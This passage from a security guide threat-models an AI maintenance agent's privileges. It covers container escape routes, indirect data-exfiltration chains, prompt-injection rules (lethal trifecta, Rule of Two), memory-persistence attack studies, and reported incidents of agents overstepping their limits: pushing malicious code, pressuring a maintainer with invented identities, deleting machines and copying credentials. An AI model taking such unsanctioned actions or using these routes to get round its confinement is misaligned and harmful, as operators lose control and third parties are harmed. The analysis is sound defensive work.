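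Assuming the worst about an agent's behaviour need not mean treating every outcome as critical. An agent that can only read public documentation has a mild worst case, however hostile it is. The problem is harder to avoid with the maintenance agent, because its six privileges put almost every outcome on the company's list within reach. If all of them were rated "critical", the security team would not know where to begin, so it helps to ask how capable the agent would have to be to cause each one.

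### Tiers of assumed capability

ClawLess, the system that Lu and colleagues built to confine agents, rests on two assumptions that contradict each other if taken literally. The first is that agents can attack any security mechanism, which would include ClawLess. Lu and colleagues avoid this conclusion only through the second assumption, that their own enforcement layer is flawless. Adding another mechanism to protect that layer would not help, because the agent could attack the new mechanism as well.

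Lu and colleagues try to keep the trusted code small. They count 37 published vulnerabilities over ten years in Docker, the standard container software, five of them with severity scores above 9 out of 10. They count one for the kind of container they chose, which places an extra software layer between the agent and the host's operating system. Such counts also depend on how many people use a product and how hard they look for flaws, but the difference gives some reason to prefer the option with less trusted code.

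In its August 2026 report on the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI concluded that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust, and recommended several overlapping, independent controls. If two controls each fail once in a hundred attempts, they will fail together once in ten thousand attempts if their failures are unrelated, but once in a hundred if the same flaw defeats both. Relying on independence to answer the regress therefore brings probability back into the worst-case analysis.

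An analyst can resolve more of the contradiction by assuming a level of ability, working out what the agent could do at that level, and repeating this for higher levels. Three levels would be enough for the maintenance agent.

| Tier | What the agent can do | Barriers that count |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Uses its tools in the normal way, whether by mistake or on someone else's instructions | Restricted keys, network limits and standard containers |
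| Active search | Looks for any credential, setting or route within reach, and combines what it finds | Controls that someone has tested for gaps and that the agent cannot change |
| New flaws | Finds and uses unknown flaws in the software that confines it | Independent layers, and privileges that the agent does not have and cannot obtain |

An analyst can trust well-tested enforcement software in the first two tiers without contradicting the assumptions about the agent, but no single layer is enough in the third. The tiers also help to rank critical scenarios. A database that one mistaken command can delete deserves attention before a route that requires a new flaw in container software. The tiers do not solve the problem that a capable enough agent could defeat each added layer. The only protection against such an agent is to keep the asset somewhere the agent cannot reach.

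Choosing a tier depends on capability tests, which can be misleading. The GPT-5.6 system card, published on 9 July 2026, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets in testing. Within days, it was one of two models involved in the Hugging Face intrusion, which OpenAI later cited as proof that agents working together can successfully attack hardened production systems. An unreleased research model carried out much of the intrusion, so the incident does not directly refute the test result. Even so, an operator who treated that result as the upper limit of what an agent could do would have underestimated the threat. Planning for at least one tier above what the tests show is safer.

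### How often agents exceed their authority

The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge by seven models in July 2026. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
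|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. None of the agents broke out of the test environment. AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools, and they used the same access to contact strangers.

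The overall rate of about 8% is weak evidence about ordinary use. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, and some later agents reused accounts and material that an earlier one had left behind, so the runs were not fully independent. AISI also could not determine how far the agents believed the situation was a fictional test. The faulty prompt does not fully explain the actions, because some agents took them even when they had the instructions they needed.

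OpenAI's figures come from a test closer to everyday work. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the model and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, continue its staff's coding sessions from partway through, and an automated monitor rated the results from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers conduct that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or switching off monitoring. GPT-5.6 Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5, though OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low. OpenAI had not observed GPT-5.6 Sol at level 4, which requires a broader misaligned plan.

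OpenAI detected the deletion of the wrong virtual machines while monitoring internal use. It also detected a case in which the model, asked to keep a job running, found stored credentials and copied them to another machine without permission. OpenAI attributes such conduct mainly to eagerness to finish the task and a habit of treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. The simulation was imperfect. When a model was shown a real session and a simulated one and had to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart. OpenAI also warns that internal use differs from its customers' use.

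A model's set-up can change these rates a great deal. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task during a cybersecurity evaluation. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with a production system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) and *harness* (the program that runs the model and its tools). The comparison was with the simpler prompts that OpenAI uses to evaluate research models. In its report, OpenAI calls the production harness the ChatGPT harness in one place and the Codex harness, used for its coding agent, in another, so the exact set-up is unclear. If the result holds up, better instructions and a better harness are among the easiest improvements an operator can make. However, the production figure does not apply to an agent that runs with neither.

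### What a low rate can settle

A low rate per run can still add up to a likely event. If an agent exceeds its authority with probability p on any night, and the nights are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in n nights is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An agent that fails on one night in a thousand has about a 31% chance of failing at least once in a year. Making failures a hundred times rarer would reduce that chance to about 0.4%. But a company that then ran a hundred such agents would again have about a 31% chance of at least one failure in a year, and the possible loss would be the same as before.

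For this reason, a low rate cannot justify letting an unattended agent delete both a database and its only backups. The company might not survive the loss. AISI similarly concluded from its incident that good containment should hold even if a model tests its boundaries.

Rates matter more when the harm is recoverable, such as when the maintenance agent breaks the build. They also help the operator decide which of two similar losses to prevent first. If the rate rises from one model to the next, as it did from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the operator should review the agent's privileges before switching models, even if the new rate is still low.

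## What each of the six privileges permits

An operator can look up what most of the maintenance agent's privileges permit in the manuals for operating systems and container software. Comparing the agent with a more limited one helps show what each privilege adds. The limited agent runs under an ordinary account in a standard container, can read and change only the files of its task, and holds no credentials.

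An analyst needs to know whether a harm can be undone as well as how large it could be. UT Austin's *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of course slides on coding agents, distinguishes damage to files, which a saved copy can repair, from leaks, because "disclosure has no undo". A damaged file can be recovered only if the saved copy is stored where the agent cannot change it.

### Root access

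Root is the administrator account on Linux. When a program asks to open a file or stop another program, the kernel (the core of the operating system) checks whether the program's account has permission. On traditional Unix systems, the kernel skips all these checks for root, according to the Linux manual page *capabilities(7)*.

Linux also lets an administrator grant root's powers separately. Since version 2.2, it has divided them into units called *capabilities*, and the manual lists 41. These are unrelated to Hardy's capabilities, which are tokens for particular files. The table gives six that matter for a threat model because each can give the agent control of a barrier.

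| Linux capability | What it permits | Kept in a default Docker container? | Barrier it undermines |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE | Ignoring read, write and execute permissions on files | Yes | File permissions |
| CAP_KILL | Sending signals, including stop signals, to any program | Yes | A monitoring program in the same container |
| CAP_NET_ADMIN | Changing firewall rules and network routes | No | Network limits set on the same machine |
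| CAP_AUDIT_CONTROL | Switching the kernel's audit log on or off | No | The audit log |
| CAP_SYS_PTRACE | Reading the memory of other programs | No | Keeping a key only in another program's memory |
| CAP_SYS_MODULE | Loading code into the kernel | No | Every control that the kernel enforces |

Linux divides root's powers unevenly among capabilities. CAP_SYS_ADMIN covers so many operations that the manual calls it "the new root" and urges kernel developers not to add to it. An inventory entry such as "root with one extra capability" therefore doesn't show what the agent can do unless it names the capability.

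An agent may have root access only because nobody chose another account. According to Docker's *Running containers*, root is the default user in a container, and it keeps 14 of the 41 Linux capabilities unless the operator changes the list. With those defaults, root can alter every ordinary file in the container, install software and stop other programs, but it can't change the firewall or load code into the kernel. If the agent wrecks the container, the operator can delete it and start another from the same template.

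Root is more dangerous when the host shares directories with the container. File permissions don't restrain the agent there, so it can change files that outlast the container unless the operator shares the directory as read-only. Docker warns in its security documentation that the default capabilities and shared directories may isolate a container incompletely, either alone or combined with kernel flaws.

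A *user namespace* is a Linux feature that limits root's power by letting a program be root inside the container while the host treats it as an ordinary account. The Linux man-pages' *user_namespaces(7)* explains that only programs with privileges in the machine's original namespace can perform operations that affect the whole machine, such as setting the clock, loading code into the kernel or creating a device. Root in a separate namespace can't perform them, whatever capabilities it has there. Docker supports user namespaces but leaves them off by default. In Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many machines, the feature is stable as of version 1.36. Kubernetes' *User Namespaces* reports that several vulnerabilities rated high or critical were not exploitable with the feature active. The design proposal, Kubernetes' *KEP-127*, adds that a program that escaped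 the container would have limited impact because it would be unprivileged on the host.

Root on the host lets an agent read and change every container on the machine, along with the controls meant to confine the agent. The operator can rebuild the machine, but can't rely on logs stored there to find out what happened, because the agent could have edited them.

### Write tokens

A write token lets its holder change code that other people use. Its *scope* sets which repositories it covers and which actions it allows. A token for one repository confines a bad change to one product, while the maintenance agent's token covers all of the company's products. Some tokens also let their holder change a repository's settings, which could include making a private repository public.

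The harm also depends on rules at the code host, the service that stores the repositories. Under *branch protection*, the host refuses changes to the main version of the code until someone else approves them. The agent can then only propose a fix, and an engineer has a chance to catch a harmful one. The protection fails if the agent's token lets it switch off the rule or approve its own proposals.

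Publishing rights make a token much more dangerous because they let the holder release a package, which is software that other programs download. Customers' systems may install a new version automatically, before anyone at the company has looked at it.

An agent without publishing rights may still be able to release software through a build pipeline. Suppose the maintenance agent changes a build script. The change triggers the pipeline, which runs the script on another machine with that machine's credentials. Goel calls this *privilege amplification*, because the pipeline often has more authority than the agent. If the agent can set off several pipelines in turn, it may also bypass an approval that a person would normally give before a deployment. The authority behind a write token is therefore

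authority of W = rights of the token ∪ rights of every pipeline that runs files the token can change

where ∪ means everything in either set. Branch protection may not shrink the second part, because many companies also run pipelines on proposed changes, to test them before anyone approves them. In that case the important detail is which credentials the test runs receive. Timing matters as well. If a pipeline runs weekly, a script that the agent changed on Monday may take effect on Friday, when the agent is no longer running.

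Version control keeps earlier copies of the code, so an engineer can usually reverse a bad change to a repository. UT Austin still recommends asking for approval before an agent pushes code (sends it to a shared repository), comments on a proposed change or deploys software, because the results leave the user's machine and other people build on them. Withdrawing a tampered release doesn't remove it from the computers of customers who have already installed it.

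### Open egress

With open egress, the agent can send data to any outside address and receive data from it. Even if the agent has nothing secret to send, it can write to strangers, as agents did in the AI Security Institute's tests, and it can download hostile text or software.

An operator can't let an agent download data without also letting it send some. A request for a web page includes at least the page's address, which the receiving server can record. Permitting only downloads still makes it harder for the agent to send large amounts of data.

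With every direct connection closed, an agent can still have *indirect egress*, meaning it can pass data to a service it is allowed to use, which then sends the data on or shows it to outsiders. The company's public repository is one such route. UT Austin likewise counts pushes, comments on proposed changes and package publishing as external communication, as well as ordinary network connections.

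Some indirect routes are harder to recognise because they run through services meant for internal use. Many companies run a *package mirror*, a server that supplies their builds with copies of public software. If the agent's build requests a package that the mirror lacks, the mirror may fetch it from the internet, so an agent with no outside connection of its own can still cause one. A *build cache* stores results so that later jobs can reuse them. If the agent can write to the cache and a job with internet access reads from it, the cache links the agent to the internet. Shared services such as a ticketing system that emails customers also send text out of the company in normal use.

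The agent may also be able to reach the outside through a neighbouring container that has the access it lacks, unless someone restricts traffic between the containers. Docker compares the containers on one host to machines connected through a common network switch.

To check for indirect egress, an analyst can write x → y whenever data placed in x can reach y. The agent has egress if a chain of these arrows leads from it to any place outsiders can read, for example:

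agent → build cache → test job → internet

A firewall rule that blocks the agent's own connections closes only the agent's direct path to the internet. So for each service the agent is allowed to use, the analyst has to ask what data the agent can put into it and where that data goes next.

Indirect routes are often more limited than direct ones. A route may carry only short pieces of text, or work only when another job runs. Such a route could be enough to leak a password but not a customer database, so the inventory should record roughly how much each route can carry.

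Closing a route prevents further leaks but doesn't retrieve data that has already leaked. Changing a leaked password limits the damage by making the stolen copy useless, but there is no similar remedy for customers' medical histories or home addresses.

### Live keys

A live key is usually a *bearer credential*, which works for whoever presents it. The cloud provider checks whether the key is valid and what it allows, but not whether an engineer, a test program or a hijacked agent sent the request. Giving the maintenance agent a key therefore removes the identity check that would have kept it out of production.

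If an operator names an environment variable in the command that starts a container but doesn't give its value, Docker copies the current value from the host. Naming one variable can therefore give every program in the container access to a key, and someone reviewing the command would not see the key itself.

How much harm a key permits depends on its scope and the account it opens. A key that can only read build logs is much less dangerous than one that can delete databases. A key to a test account can do little harm if the account contains only invented data, but engineers sometimes copy real customer records into test databases to make the tests realistic. A leak from such a database is as serious as one from production.

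The lifetime of a key limits how long a stolen copy is useful, but it has less effect on what the agent itself can do, since an agent can delete a database well within an hour. The security model of Lu and colleagues separates theft of a key from its misuse through the agent more clearly. It includes a permission named *Visible*, and an agent with only this permission can refer to a credential and use it to reach a service, but cannot read its contents. A hijacker who controlled the agent could delete whatever the key allowed while the agent was running, but could not take the key and use it elsewhere after the operator had stopped the agent. An inventory should therefore record separately whether the agent can use a key and whether it can read the key's contents.

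Many agents work with a key that belongs to a person. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, Michael Scott, head of security at the data company Immuta, says he would check for this first. A senior engineer's key may open every system she has needed over several years, even when the agent is fixing a bug in only one of them. Scott argues that agents should have their own lower-trust identities and lose their access when the work ends.

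A separate identity can cause the opposite problem if its permissions are too broad. Goel describes a company-wide assistant that can read proprietary code under its own credentials. An employee with no access to a repository can ask the assistant for its contents. This is Hardy's confused deputy problem, with the assistant in place of the compiler.

Revoking a key prevents further use but doesn't reverse earlier actions. Deleted data may be recoverable from backups that the key couldn't reach. Payments and emails sent with the key are harder to recall.

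### Privileged containers

In Docker, *privileged* is a start-up setting that switches off most of what separates a container from its host. It exists for special cases, such as running Docker inside a Docker container. The maintenance agent might need to do this to build and test the company's own container images (the templates used to start containers). The table follows Docker's list of what the setting changes.

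| Restriction | What it does in an ordinary container | What the privileged setting does |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Withholds 27 of root's 41 powers | Grants all of them |
| Seccomp profile | Blocks certain requests to the kernel | Disables the default profile |
| AppArmor profile and SELinux label | Apply access rules that bind even root | Disables them |
| Devices | Keeps the host's disks and other hardware out of reach | Grants access to all of them |
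| /sys | Shows information about the kernel and hardware | Makes it writable |
| Control groups | Limit the use of memory and processors | Makes their files writable |

Docker warns that a privileged container is "not a securely sandboxed process" and can take control of the host. An analyst should therefore treat it as host access, even if the agent has never used it that way. Kubernetes' *Pod Security Standards* forbids privileged containers even under its Baseline policy, which still allows many ordinary settings.

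The operator still has to check whether any other program on the build server holds a key to the customer database, which the sample row on the maintenance agent left open. If one does, the agent can reach that key, and replacing the agent's own key won't prevent disclosure.

The setting grants less privilege when an ordinary user starts the container in *rootless* mode, where neither the container nor the software managing it has root on the host. According to Red Hat, which develops a rival container program, the container's processes then have no more privilege than the user who started them. That can still be a lot of access if the user is an engineer with production keys in her home directory.

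A container can reach the host without the privileged setting if an operator *mounts* a host directory, which makes the directory appear inside the container. Docker notes that a container given the top directory of the host's file system can change that file system without restriction. Sharing a single folder of source code is much safer. Kubernetes' *Mapping PodSecurityPolicies to Pod Security Standards* shows that the Baseline policy excludes all host mounts.

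Access to the container manager is at least as serious. The manager, which Docker calls its daemon, starts and stops containers and normally runs as root. It accepts commands through a *socket*, a communication point that looks like a file. An operator may mount the socket in a container so that a build job can start its own containers. Docker says that only trusted users should control the daemon, because anyone who does can start a container with the host's whole file system mounted. A container with access to the socket can therefore do about as much harm as a privileged one, even if it has none of the privileged settings. An inventory that records only whether a container is privileged would miss this risk.

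Operators can often avoid the privileged setting by granting the one capability or device a task needs, as Docker recommends. A job that configures network interfaces, for example, needs only CAP_NET_ADMIN. This helps less if the task needs CAP_SYS_ADMIN.

If an agent misuses host access, its operator has to rebuild the whole machine and replace every credential that any program on it held. If the machine is a build server, the operator also has to consider whether software compiled there since the agent took control is safe to ship.

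### Full toolchains

A toolchain includes compilers, package managers and interpreters (programs that run a script directly). It removes limits that depend on which programs are available, but it adds no permissions. A program that the maintenance agent compiles runs under the agent's own account, and the kernel applies the same checks to it as to any other program.

Suppose the company tries to prevent uploads by forbidding the usual file-transfer program by name. The agent can use a compiler to build another program that makes the same network requests, or a package manager to install a substitute. It can also make the requests from a script run by an interpreter, which the company can't forbid because its builds need it. The company wants to prevent an operation, but its list names only particular programs, and any number of others can perform the same operation.

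Rules about operations are easier to make complete than rules about programs. Lu and colleagues enforce their rules on *system calls*, the requests that programs make to the kernel. Linux has some near-duplicate calls, so a rule about opening files has to cover both "open" and "openat". But the set of system calls is finite and changes slowly, so Lu and colleagues could match them to permissions in their model. Nobody could compile a similar list of every program that uploads files. A list of permitted programs is stronger than a list of forbidden ones, but it also fails if it includes a general-purpose interpreter.

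Package managers add the risk of installing someone else's hostile code. UT Austin points out that an installed package runs with the privileges of whoever installed it. If the maintenance agent installs a malicious package as root, the package's author gains whatever privileges the agent holds.

For this reason Lu and colleagues treat running a program differently from reading or writing a file. A more trusted part of a system can safely have wider permission to read and write. It should have narrower permission to run unfamiliar programs, because running one hands over its own authority. They therefore define a permission called *NoExecute* and require downloaded scripts to run in a separate sandbox. For every file, process or connection e, the permissions must satisfy

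P(e, Sandbox) ⊆ P(e, Agent) ⊆ P(e, Monitor)

where ⊆ means "no more than" and the monitor is the layer that enforces the rules. The sandboxed script can do no more than the agent, and the agent can do no more than the monitor.

A toolchain is least dangerous on a disposable machine with no credentials and no outside connections, where a bad program can waste computing time and damage the task's files. Removing the compiler from the maintenance agent's container would do little, because the program that runs the agent's loop may need an interpreter. Replacing the shell with a few fixed tools, such as one that edits a file and one that runs the existing tests, limits the agent more. Even then, an agent that can edit the tests can choose what code the test tool runs.

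Discarding the machine undoes the toolchain's own effects. Harm that a newly compiled program does with another privilege, such as an upload, is as permanent as if an existing program had done it.

### Four kinds of container

The importance of root access and a privileged container depends partly on what separates the container from the host. Lu and colleagues compare four designs. The ratings in the table are their judgements. "Interaction" means how easily programs inside can work with the host.

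| Type | Example | What separates the agent from the host | Compatibility | Interaction | Ease of deployment | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard container | Docker | Restrictions in the host's own kernel | High | High | High | Low |
| User-space kernel | gVisor | A second kernel that runs as an ordinary program | High | High | High | High |
| Virtual machine | Kata Containers | Hardware support and a separate kernel | High | Medium | Low | High |
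| Confidential container | CoCo | A separate kernel in a protected area of the hardware | Low | Low | Low | Highest |

In a standard container, the agent's programs make requests directly to the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel may expose the host. A user-space kernel such as gVisor handles most of these requests itself, which leaves fewer ways to reach the host's kernel. A virtual machine gives the agent its own complete kernel. An agent with root inside the virtual machine controls that kernel, but still has to get past the virtualisation software and hardware to affect the host.

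Docker's documentation supports the reasoning behind the low rating but not the rating itself. It lists kernel security first among the areas to review, yet concludes that Docker containers are "by default, quite secure", especially if programs inside don't run as root. The assessments differ mainly because Docker assumes an intruder in something like a web application, while Lu and colleagues assume an agent that can attack any security mechanism.

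Lu and colleagues report 37 vulnerabilities for Docker and one for user-space kernels over ten years, but these counts are weaker evidence than the designs. For Docker they cite a listing on CVE Details, a site that compiles published vulnerabilities by product. Flaws in the Linux kernel normally appear under Linux, so the 37 probably omit the weakness they blame most. They cite no source for the user-space kernel count, and Google released gVisor, one such kernel, only in 2018, so it hasn't had ten years to accumulate reports.

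Two of the other ratings also need qualifying. Lu and colleagues say that virtual machines require too much privilege to deploy in cloud environments. That is an obstacle for a company that wants to start virtual machines inside one it already rents, but the company could rent a separate machine for the agent instead. Confidential containers rate highest because their security doesn't depend on the software that manages virtual machines. Their distinctive benefit is to protect their contents from the host, but the maintenance agent's operator mainly wants to stop the agent from harming the host. The extra protection could even hinder monitoring if it prevents the host from inspecting the agent's memory.

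No type of container limits what the cloud key or the write token can do outside it. A maintenance agent in the strongest virtual machine could still use its key to delete the customer database, because the cloud provider would receive the same request with or without the virtual machine.

### The six privileges compared

The table lists what each privilege permits on its own, assuming that an agent with a key or token can reach the service that accepts it and that the privileged container runs as root rather than in rootless mode.

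| Privilege | Limit removed | Harm possible alone | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root access (R) | File permissions and control over other programs, within the container or on the host | In a container, destroys its files and stops its monitoring. On the host, controls the whole machine. | A rebuild restores the system, but logs stored there are unreliable and secrets stay exposed. |
| Write tokens (W) | Control over who changes shared code | Sabotages code, and can do whatever the pipelines it triggers can do | Version history restores code. Installed releases and published secrets are beyond recall. |
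| Open egress (E) | Control over where data goes and comes from | Sends out anything the agent can read, contacts strangers and brings in hostile material | None for data already sent, although changing a leaked password makes the copy useless |
| Live keys (K) | The identity check at a production service | Reads, changes or deletes whatever the key covers | Backups outside the key's reach restore deleted data. Disclosure is permanent. |
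| Privileged container (P) | Separation from the host | Takes control of the host and every container on it | The operator must rebuild the host, replace its credentials and check software built there. |
| Full toolchain (T) | Limits based on which programs are available | Wastes computing time, damages the task's files or runs a hostile package with the agent's authority | Discarding the machine is enough if the agent holds nothing else. |

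## Two rules for spotting dangerous combinations

Six privileges form 57 combinations of two or more, and few developers will check them all before giving an agent a new tool. Two rules published in 2025 offer a quicker test. Each lists three properties that a single agent should not have together.

### The lethal trifecta

The *lethal trifecta* is a warning about data theft from Simon Willison, a software developer who was among the first to use the term "prompt injection". In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he listed three properties that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

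- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out

Untrusted content is on the list because it allows prompt injection. If an assistant can read email, anyone who emails it can give it instructions. Willison's example is a message with instructions to forward the user's password-reset emails to the attacker and then delete them.

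A single product can supply all three properties. Willison cites GitHub's official connector for agents, which could read public bug reports, read private repositories and create pull requests (proposed changes to code) that exposed the private data. Users also create the combination themselves when they connect tools from different suppliers. A supplier that learns of a leak in its own product usually blocks the route the data took, but no supplier can do that for a set of tools a user has combined.

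Willison therefore advises users to remove one of the three properties entirely. He distrusts filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, because a determined attacker will look for the attacks they miss. In his posts tagged "lethal-trifecta" (2025), he adds that the agent's ability to send data out is generally the easiest property to remove.

The leak rule of Lu and colleagues has no condition about untrusted content. Willison's trifecta adds one, which describes how an outsider gains control of the agent, so the trifecta covers only one threat source, hijacking.

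### From Chromium's rule to Meta's

A similar but older rule comes from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Under Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, code may have at most two of three properties: untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. In an unsafe language, such as C++, a programming error can corrupt the computer's memory and may let an attacker take over the program. As of March 2019, all but about 5 of Chromium's 130 public critical-severity bugs were obviously due to memory corruption.

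Chrome's security team generally refuses to approve code that has all three properties. A developer can get approval by switching to a safe language, moving the code into a sandbox with few privileges, or proving cryptographically that the input comes from a trusted company. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, dates the rule to 2019 and reports that a reader pointed out its similarity to his trifecta two months after he described the trifecta.

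Meta, the company that owns Facebook, credits both ideas as inspirations for its own rule. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, is meant to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. In the meantime, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data
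- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

To *change state* is to alter something the agent's tools can reach, for example by deleting a record or editing code. A *session* lasts as long as the agent works from one context window, which is the text the model can process at once. Meta says that an agent should not work autonomously if its task needs all three properties in one session. A person must approve its actions, or the operator needs another reliable way to check them.

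The analogy with Chromium is imperfect because a programmer can replace C++ with a safe language, but nobody can yet supply a model immune to hostile text. In Chromium's terms, every agent already has the "unsafe language" property, so Chromium's rule would allow it only one of the other two. Meta's rule is more permissive because it splits privilege into access and action, and lets an agent combine either one with untrustworthy input.

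Meta demonstrates the rule on Email-Bot, an invented assistant that summarises new mail, consults old mail and sends replies. A spam message contains instructions to collect the private contents of the inbox and send them to the attacker. The attack works because Email-Bot reads the spam (A), can see the inbox (B) and can send mail (C). Removing any one property stops it:

- Without A, Email-Bot reads mail only from trusted senders, so the attacker's text never reaches the model.
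- Without B, it runs in something like a test environment, where there is no private mail to steal.
- Without C, it can write only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft before it goes out.

These remedies work less well in practice. Rebholz (2025), in *AI Systems Have Porous Boundaries*, a post for a company that sells security for AI agents, points out that attackers often take over genuine accounts and write to the owner's contacts, so hostile mail can come from a close friend's address. Rebholz also objects that checking drafts shifts the burden to users, who often fail at it. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security practitioner's notes on Meta's post, raises the more basic problem that spam and private mail arrive in the same inbox, which makes it unclear how a developer could separate A from B.

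An agent's configuration can also change during a session. In Meta's example, the agent starts with internet access but no access to internal systems, and communication is permanently disabled before it accesses those systems. Lu and colleagues make a similar switch, withdrawing outbound connections after the agent reads sensitive data. To satisfy Meta's rule, the switch would also have to block harmful writes, because they fall under C too.

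### Changes of state and the dispute over "safe"

The trifecta covers only data theft. If a hostile bug report leads the maintenance agent to delete the customer database, no data leaves the company, so closing every outbound channel would not prevent the deletion. In his blog series *Prompt injection*, Willison (2025) acknowledged this limit and welcomed Meta's addition of state changes, which extends its rule to deletion, sabotage and unwanted purchases.

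Meta's original diagram, which Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes, labelled the overlap between any two properties "Safe". Willison later added a note to his post saying that this was wrong for A and C, because an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data or private systems. He also saw that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

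Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system, including ones that aren't private. An agent without B may write and communicate freely only where nothing important to its user's security is at stake, such as in a tight sandbox. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". In a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, reproduced by frontpage, Ayzenberg called the criticism "100% valid" and described the rule as a minimum bar.

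Ayzenberg's definition answers the objection, but it makes the rule harder to apply. If B includes any system where a change could do serious harm, an agent that can make such a change has both B and C, so the only remaining question is whether it reads untrustworthy input. A developer who takes "sensitive" to mean "confidential" will wrongly leave a public repository out of B because it holds no secrets, even though it may supply code to thousands of customers.

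A two-part test in UT Austin's course slides avoids the ambiguity. An agent fails if it combines an untrusted source with a *dangerous sink*, meaning a shell, file, network connection or cloud service through which it can change or disclose something. The slides credit this framing to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). The test leads to Willison's answer for A and C without an exception. But almost any agent that reads the web and can save a file would fail, so the test is less useful for deciding which agents to worry about.

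### The maintenance agent and three variants

The maintenance agent reads bug reports from strangers, holds a key to customer records and can contact any address, so it fails both rules. The table compares it with three variants that a company might consider safer. In the second variant, the agent can reach only the cloud service and the code host. In the third, one session reads bug reports and writes notes, and a later session reads the notes and uses the key and the open connection.

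| Set-up | Lethal trifecta | Agents Rule of Two | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | Fails | Fails | Theft, destruction and sabotage |
| No untrusted input | Passes | Passes | Destruction or disclosure by error or on the agent's own initiative |
| No direct egress, but a writable public repository | Fails, if the developer counts the repository as a way out | Fails | Theft through the repository, and destruction with the key |
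| Properties split between two sessions with shared memory | Fails, if the developer treats the sessions as one system | Each session passes, if the developer trusts the notes | The same as for the original agent |

Both rules correctly forbid running the original agent unattended. Meta's exception for supervised use is little help while a company's engineers are asleep, although the agent could prepare risky changes for someone to approve in the morning. Taking away the cloud key would not remove all the agent's access to private data because, as Duffield notes on his blog, an agent's codebase is itself private data and a bug ticket may contain confidential details.

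**No untrusted input.** Suppose the agent accepts bug reports only from the company's own engineers. If it reads nothing that an outsider can influence, prompt injection is no longer a threat, and both rules correctly give that result. That condition is hard to meet because engineers paste customers' messages into reports, and open egress lets the agent fetch web pages and packages that strangers wrote. In the Hacker News discussion, Willison said that anything an attacker might be able to fill in counts as untrusted, including a customer database with a public form. One participant in the frontpage thread replied that a business's most trusted data would then be untrusted as soon as a model read it.

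Meta's own example of a coding agent without A shows the same difficulty. Its developers would filter everything the agent reads by author, and people would review the filter's mistakes. mbgsec doubts that this would work for code, because most commits (recorded changes) have no cryptographic signature proving who made them.

**No direct egress.** Willison's trifecta counts any route that could carry stolen data as external communication, so a developer who checks only the firewall would be wrong to pass this variant. In another case he describes, researchers at General Analysis showed that a hostile support ticket could make an agent for Supabase, a database service, copy secret tokens into a reply that the attacker could read. The only outward channel was a write to the database, and a read-only connection would have closed it.

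Meta's rule is easier to apply correctly here. Writing to a repository changes state, whether or not outsiders can read the result, so the developer doesn't need to notice that the repository is public.

Notes shared between sessions can carry hostile text from one session to the next. Meta's rule doesn't account for this, because it covers only a single session and assumes that a fresh context window leaves the text behind. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of attack with 486 cases and five models. The researchers gave an agent hostile input in one session, discarded the conversation but kept the agent's stored files and memory, and then made an innocent request in a new session. On average, the full attack succeeded in about 42% of cases. The rate was 74% when the attacker wanted the agent to accept a false fact and 36% when the aim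 was to redirect or extend the agent's actions, which is closer to the maintenance agent's problem.

The risk extends beyond the models in that study. *ZoneClaw* (2026) reports similar tests on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in which stored text influenced unrelated later tasks in 53% to 100% of trials, depending on the scenario. Each setting had only 15 trials, so the differences between scenarios are uncertain, but stored text can clearly influence later tasks.

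Memory can carry secrets too. In a test case from *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), an agent stores a confidential revenue forecast on one day and includes it in an operations report three days later. If the maintenance agent had the key in its first session and open egress in its second, a customer record could leave the company the same way.

Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* proposes persistent memory as a fourth dangerous capability. A simpler fix is to give memory the properties of the sessions that write to it. Notes from a session that read strangers' text count as untrustworthy input, and notes from a session that read secrets count as private data. A commenter in the frontpage thread argued for the first of these points, and mbgsec asked whether Meta's C includes an agent's own notes. If memory is counted this way, the second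 session has A, B and C, so it fails.

The sessions can still cooperate if they exchange much less information. Willison describes a design in which sub-agents each read one untrusted file and return only a yes or no answer to a question such as whether the file is an invoice. A hostile file can cause a wrong answer, but its instructions can't get past the sub-agent that reads it.

### Mistakes and ungraded privileges

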